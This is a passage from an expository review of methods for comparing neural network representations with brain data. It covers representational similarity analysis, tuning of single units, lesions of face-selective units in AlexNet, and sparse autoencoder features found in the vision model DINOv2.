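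RSA can also make similar systems look different. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) imagine four neurons that encode an angle. Each responds most at its preferred angle and stops responding 90 degrees away from it. If the preferred angles are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, a stimulus at 0 degrees activates only the first neuron and a stimulus at 90 degrees only the second. We calculate the similarity of the two patterns by multiplying the responses neuron by neuron and adding up the products, which gives 0. If all four preferences shift by 45 degrees, each stimulus activates two neurons at a strength of 0.71. One of those neurons responds to both stimuli, so the similarity rises to 0.5. A weighted sum of the responses can recover the angle perfectly in both cases.

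The same thing happened when they trained 1,000 small networks to reproduce rotated copies of a handwritten character. The more two networks differed in where their preferred angles fell, the less similar their geometries were (*r* = −0.91), but a network's preferred angles were not clearly related to how well it reproduced the image. The effect fades when many broadly tuned neurons cover the circle, so it may be small in large populations.

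### Evidence that tuning is not arbitrary

If tuning directions were arbitrary, we would not expect separate brains or separately trained networks to share them. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, devised a score that pairs the units of two systems by how similar their tuning is. A unit can divide its match among several partners, so the score can compare systems of different sizes. Unlike RSA, the score falls if one of the systems is rotated. They found that single-unit tuning agreed more than chance would predict, even in deep layers of networks and in brains.

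Researchers call tuning directions that recur in this way "privileged axes". In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) found that these axes are consistent between people, between networks with different architectures and training goals, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of sensory input. They also report that using these axes reduces the number of active neurons and the amount of wiring that later stages need. However, *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) describes a case in which apparent agreement between networks disappeared at the level of single neurons.

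Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025), in *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks*, show how attention to tuning can change how a model is judged. They began with the puzzle that networks trained on photographs seem to predict the dorsal stream (which guides action) and the lateral stream (which handles motion and social information) about as well as they predict the ventral stream, even though the three streams do different jobs.

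The team broke down each stream's responses into 20 components, and did the same for the networks. Neither a component's response to a picture nor its share in a voxel could be negative. They then counted two pictures as linked if the same component responded most to both, and averaged these links over 50 runs of the procedure. Their measure, sparse component alignment (SCA), is the correlation between the brain's links and the network's. For a trained AlexNet, the three methods gave these scores, which are comparable only within a row:

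| Method | Ventral | Lateral | Dorsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding model | 0.180 | 0.179 | 0.232 |
| RSA | 0.347 | 0.222 | 0.199 |
| SCA | 0.187 | 0.047 | 0.058 |

The dorsal stream scores highest with the encoding model, but with SCA the ventral stream scores more than three times as high as either of the others. RSA also favoured the ventral stream, but less strongly. Some of the contrast seems to come from the way SCA links pictures, because when Marvi and colleagues matched the same components one to one, they found only modest similarity in all three streams. Their method, like Konkle's, does not allow negative numbers, so it cannot independently test that assumption.

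### The case for geometry

The best argument for ignoring tuning is that a later brain area may not depend on it. If the area computes weighted sums of its inputs, as an encoding model does, new weights can make up for any rotation. For this reason, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth call insensitivity to rotation a reasonable aim, even though they criticize RSA. Recordings from epilepsy patients offer some support too. According to Neuroscience News' *Why Your Brain and Mine Agree on What We See*, each patient's neurons responded differently to the same image, but the relations between the responses were consistent across patients. But electrodes reach only a few places in each brain, so they could easily miss tuning that the patients shared.

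Prince, Alvarez and Konkle accept the point about weighted sums, but doubt that a later area connects to every unit. To test how few connections are enough, they trained a readout to name ImageNet categories from one of the network's last layers while penalising large weights. About 85% of the weights ended up close to zero, and accuracy was only about one percentage point lower than with an unrestricted readout.

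They also point out that a unit in AlexNet passes on positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. If a face unit's totals for the face, the street and the beach are 4, −1 and −3, it passes on 4, 0 and 0, which loses the difference between the street and the beach. A unit with the opposite totals, −4, 1 and 3, passes on 0, 1 and 3. Regression on the totals treats these two units as interchangeable, but they send different information to the next layer.

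This is a good reason to care about tuning, but a weaker reason to ban negative weights. The next layer can still give its inputs negative weights, and brains have inhibitory neurons, which suppress the activity of others. Low responses may also be informative. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes neurons in V4, a mid-level visual area, whose responses change gradually from the images that activate them most to those that activate them least. The positive constraint is therefore a hypothesis about the neural code. The face-area test doesn't confirm it, because the constraint would make oppositely tuned units fit worse whether or not it holds in the brain.

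A voxel adds up its neurons' responses without subtracting any, which favours positive weights. But the voxel's tuning may not match that of any neuron inside it. If half of its neurons responded in the pattern 1, −2, 1 and the other half in the pattern 1, 1, −2, the voxel would look face-selective although none of its neurons was, and the lasso would wrongly match it to a face unit. This is less of a worry for face areas, because Tsao and colleagues found a region in monkeys that consisted entirely of face-selective cells.

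The choice between geometry and tuning might matter less for hard tasks. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) consider two networks that solve the same hard task with no redundant units. They prove that if a linear map turns one network's responses into the other's at two adjacent layers, the individual units in the earlier layer must also match, except in scale. This is because mismatched units would lose different information when the networks set negative totals to zero, and the next layers would no longer correspond. For RSA, a similar result holds only after correcting for duplicated units and other redundancy.

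Yamins and Nayebi suggest that the field should stop searching for one right measure. But their theorems apply only when whole layers match almost perfectly, and they leave open whether real networks or brains are free of redundancy. The 100 scene units were only a small part of a layer and predicted the face area far from perfectly, so the theorems give no reason to think those units shared the face area's tuning.

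## From matching units to testing features inside AI models

A high brain score for a network's face units doesn't show what those units do inside the network. Prince and colleagues found this out by switching off the units in the label-free AlexNet they had compared with 11 category-selective brain areas.

### Silencing the face units

They first looked for selective units with a localiser, a standard set of pictures that brain researchers use to find face areas. It contains faces, bodies, scenes, words, objects and scrambled images. A unit counted as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to each of the other kinds of image. In one late layer, 35.7% of the units were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words. In an untrained AlexNet, 14.6% of the units in the same layer were selective, but their preferences were about half as strong and did not carry over to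 a second set of pictures.

The team then set the output of every face-selective unit to zero, in all layers, and measured how often the correct ImageNet category was still among the network's five best guesses. The intact network scored 61.5% on this measure. ImageNet has no category called "face", so the team used half of the test photographs to find the ten categories where accuracy fell most and the other half to measure the drop. Accuracy on those ten fell by 53.2 percentage points. When the team set the scene units to zero instead, accuracy on the same ten rose by 2.4 points.

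Some of the damage was unexpected. Without its face units, the network had the most trouble with several breeds of dog and with things that often appear alongside people, such as seat belts and cradles. Without its word units, it had trouble with insects, padlocks and wallets.

Losing that many units might do harm regardless of what they respond to. To check, the team silenced randomly chosen units, matching the number of selective units in each layer. No group of categories was affected much more than the rest. The selective damage therefore depends on silencing units with similar tuning, which a correlation with brain data could not have shown.

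Like the other results from label-free networks, the experiment shows what is possible without labels, but not how the brain came to divide up its work. The detailed effects of the damage have also not been tested in people. Prince and colleagues leave open whether disrupting a face area would also make dogs harder to recognise, and to a similar degree, or would affect only a few special categories.

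### Learning a dictionary of features

A localiser can only find the kinds of selectivity that its pictures test for. Interpretability researchers, who study how AI models work inside, often want to discover features that nobody thought to look for. They also distrust single units, because many respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network has to represent more features than it has units, so it spreads them over overlapping sets of units.

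Suppose a layer has two units that respond to three features. Fur produces the responses 1 and 0, grass produces 0 and 1, and shadow produces 0.7 and 0.7. If part of an image produces 0.7 and 0.7, it could contain a shadow, or a bit of fur and a bit of grass. When features are rare, one feature is a more likely explanation than two at once, so a method that uses as few features as possible would choose shadow.

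A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activity of a larger one, applies this idea on a large scale. Its encoder turns a list of unit responses into a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero and none negative. Its decoder has a dictionary of unit response patterns, one for each feature. The decoder multiplies each active feature's pattern by the feature's strength and adds up the results. Training makes this sum as close as possible to the original responses.

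Fel, Lubana and colleagues, including Konkle, found in *Archetypal SAE* (2025) that the dictionary can depend heavily on chance. They trained the same SAE four times on the same data, changing only the random seed. They then paired the entries of different dictionaries to make the pairs as similar as possible and averaged the cosines, so identical dictionaries would score 1. For TopK, a common type of SAE that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, the average was 0.54 on the vision model DINOv2. This could mean that roughly half the concepts survive a rerun and the rest are new, as Fel and colleagues interpret it, or that every entry turned by about 57 degrees.

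Their solution, the archetypal SAE, requires each dictionary entry to be a weighted average of real activations, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. In an ordinary SAE, an entry can point anywhere, even towards patterns of activity that the model never produces. Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations would be impractical, so the team first condensed them to 32,000 representative points. A relaxed version lets entries fall slightly outside the range of these points. The table compares this version with TopK and two older ways of splitting data into parts, all on DINOv2.

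| Method | Variance reconstructed | Stability across runs |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 |
| Semi-NMF (older method) | 67.4% | 0.925 |
| Convex NMF (older method) | 55.5% | 0.933 |

The relaxed version is as stable as the older methods and reconstructs the activations about as well as TopK. However, some of its stability may come from the procedure. The representative points stay fixed during training, and in the published pseudocode each dictionary entry starts as one of them. Runs that use the same points therefore start with the same dictionary.

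A stable method could still make the same mistake every time, so the team tested the SAEs on collages whose contents they knew. Each collage showed four objects, such as gems, and the team checked whether each kind of object had a feature that signalled its presence. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE averaged 94% accuracy and the TopK SAE 81%. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a feature that was never active would be right 56% to 80% of the time. Each collage showed only four of the 9 to 20 kinds of object in its set.

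A second test measured how closely dictionary entries matched the directions that a model's own classifier uses to name objects. For a vision transformer (a network that cuts images into patches) and a dictionary of 32,000 entries, the average similarity between each direction and its closest entry was 0.29 with TopK and 0.50 with the loosest archetypal setting. That setting did worse than TopK on another network, ConvNeXt, with a dictionary of only 512 entries.

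*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) suggests that instability may matter less than the average implies. Features that reappeared across runs carried most of the signal needed for reconstruction and prediction, and the unstable ones added little. Researchers might therefore get a fairly trustworthy dictionary by training several ordinary SAEs and keeping the features that recur.

### What the dictionary found in DINOv2

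*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used an archetypal SAE to study DINOv2 in detail. Thomas Fel, the first author of both papers, told Lang (*A Beautiful Puzzle*, 2026) that Konkle was one of his advisors on this work.

DINOv2 was trained on unlabelled images. It represents each patch of an image with 768 numbers, which the SAE converts into a combination of at most eight features from a dictionary of 32,000. To see what the features are for, the team calculated how much each one contributed to simple readouts that use DINOv2's activity to name objects, trace their outlines or judge depth.

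The features that mattered most for depth fell into three families. One responded to perspective cues such as converging lines, another to shadows and gradual changes in light, and the third to abrupt changes in texture or fine detail. Vision scientists have long known that people can use such cues to judge distance with one eye. The team separated the families by altering pictures, for example by blurring away the shadows, and measuring which features responded differently. Some features responded to a mixture of cues. The 50 most important features for tracing outlines were all active along the edges of objects.

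For several ImageNet categories, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three most important features was active across much of the picture but not on the animal. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" concepts. When the researchers masked the rabbit, the feature was no longer active in the background, so it must depend on the rabbit. A heat map of the feature would not show this dependence and would suggest that the model recognises rabbits by their background.

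The paper also questions the usual view that each feature is a direction in the space of activity, and that the feature is stronger the further the activity extends in that direction. On that view, the dictionary's directions should be nearly at right angles. Fel told Lang that the geometry resembles such an arrangement, but the paper reports that some entries cluster together and others form opposite pairs, such as white and black. It proposes that a patch's activity is the sum of several blends, each combining landmarks of one kind. A patch might be close to "rabbit" among animals, "brown" among colours and "fluffy" among textures. A concept would then be a region around a landmark, and pushing the model's activity past the landmark would not make the concept stronger. The authors call their evidence for this preliminary.

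### Single units or learned features

Konkle's papers on the brain treat the tuning of single units as meaningful. *Into the Rabbit Hull* reviews reasons to look beyond single units, including superposition, and each entry in its dictionary involves many units. The papers do not reconcile these positions, but their results suggest some ways to do so.

AlexNet sets negative totals to zero, which gives single units a special role. The DINOv2 activity that the SAE analysed is a sum of contributions from many parts of the network, and simple readouts can use any weighted sum of it, so there is less reason to expect features to line up with units. This difference between the networks can't remove the whole conflict, because *Into the Rabbit Hull* makes its case against single units for neural networks in general.

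The lesion results also don't require each face-selective unit to respond only to faces. The trouble with dogs and seat belts suggests that many respond to other things too, but the team silenced these units as a group, and a group can do a distinct job even if none of its members represents just one thing.

Tuning could recur across brains and networks without being easy to interpret. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) suggest that different networks may learn similar mixtures of the same features. The shared tuning that Khosla and others have found would then be real, but each unit would still represent a mixture of features.

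Both lines of work also impose sparsity and non-negativity, but on different quantities. Prince and colleagues constrain the weights that link network units to a voxel. An SAE constrains the strengths of its features, while its dictionary entries can contain negative numbers. The similar constraints are therefore weak evidence that the two methods have found the same structure.

The constraint may also create some of the structure that the SAE appears to find. An SAE that can't give "white" a negative strength needs a separate entry for "black", which could explain the opposite pairs in DINOv2. In the abstract of a 2026 talk, William Dorrell similarly traces such pairs to the way sparsity and non-negativity interact with the data. The abstract is on the website of a Harvard reading club, PRISM's *Perspectives on Interpretability in Sciences and ML*.

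A direct test would be to train an SAE on the same AlexNet, silence the SAE's face features in one run and the network's face units in another, and compare the damage. If silencing a few features impaired face recognition with less harm to the recognition of dogs and seat belts, the features would be the better description of how the network works. None of these papers includes this test.

### When silence carries information

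Suppose one picture gives an AlexNet unit inputs of 6 and −6, and another gives it no input. The unit's output is 0 both times, although the first picture contains strong evidence for the unit's feature and equally strong evidence against it. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024), Konkle and her co-authors study pictures like the first, which excite and inhibit a feature at the same time. They argue that researchers have neglected inhibition, even though networks need it to make features selective. These pictures are harder to interpret when a unit mixes several features, which is called superposition, because the opposing inputs may come from unrelated features.

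A conference abstract, *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, makes a related argument. About half of the learned weights in a typical network are negative, so explaining a rabbit detector as a combination of detectors for legs, ears and eyes, as researchers often do, leaves out whatever stops the detector from responding to other things.

Inhibition complicates how Prince and colleagues interpret their lesions. They found that the more strongly a category activated a group of units, the more silencing that group impaired recognition of the category (an average *r* of −0.57). They concluded that strong activity is a fairly reliable sign of what units are for. But part of this link is built into the method. If a unit's output for a picture is already zero, setting it to zero changes nothing, so the lesions could not show whether the unit's silence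 was informative. One way to test that would be to replace each unit's output with its average over many pictures, which would remove informative silences as well as informative responses.

Silencing the face units may also have removed signals that inhibited other units through negative weights. DINOv2's "Elsewhere" features are another reason to be careful when interpreting positive activity, since a strong response on one patch indicates that the animal is elsewhere in the image.

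### What a better brain score adds

Superposition may also lower the scores networks get when researchers compare them with each other or with brains. Longon and colleagues, whose paper Konkle did not co-write, give the example of two networks with the same features. In one, each unit represents a single feature, and in the other, each unit mixes three unrelated features equally. Even the best-matched units would then have a correlation of only 1/√3, or about 0.58.

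To undo such mixing, they trained TopK SAEs on the activity of two image networks, without using any brain data. They then used the SAE features instead of the original units to predict responses in the high-level visual cortex of four NSD volunteers. For the volunteer whose results they report in detail, the prediction improved by 13.9% for ResNet50 and by 3.5% for a vision transformer, and the other three volunteers showed a similar pattern. But when the team compared two separately trained copies of ResNet50, SAE features improved the match in a late layer and worsened it in a middle one.

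An SAE sets weak features to zero and produces more features than there were units, which gives the regression new predictors. A rotation alone would have left the encoding score unchanged. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the SAE may have built new representations instead of uncovering existing ones. They also say it is uncertain whether brains use superposition.

Even a genuine improvement would not validate any single feature, because the score measures how well a weighted sum of many features predicts the brain data. Longon and colleagues used TopK SAEs, the type whose dictionaries differed so much between runs on DINOv2. Two different dictionaries might both improve the prediction, and the brain data would not show which one, if either, contained the features the network uses.

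Neuroscience has contributed more to this work through its experiments. The localiser let Prince and colleagues choose units before testing them, and studies of brain damage suggested what to test. Knowledge of depth cues helped Fel and colleagues decide which parts of a picture to alter. In each case, the evidence about the model came from changing the model or its input. Neither of the SAE papers Konkle co-wrote tests its features against brain recordings.

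A feature could also matter to a model without a counterpart in the brain. DINOv2 has a few extra slots, called registers, that don't correspond to any patch of the image. Hundreds of its features are active only there, and those the team examined respond to properties of the whole picture, such as motion blur or lens distortion. An account of how DINOv2 works has to include these features, whether or not visual cortex has anything similar.
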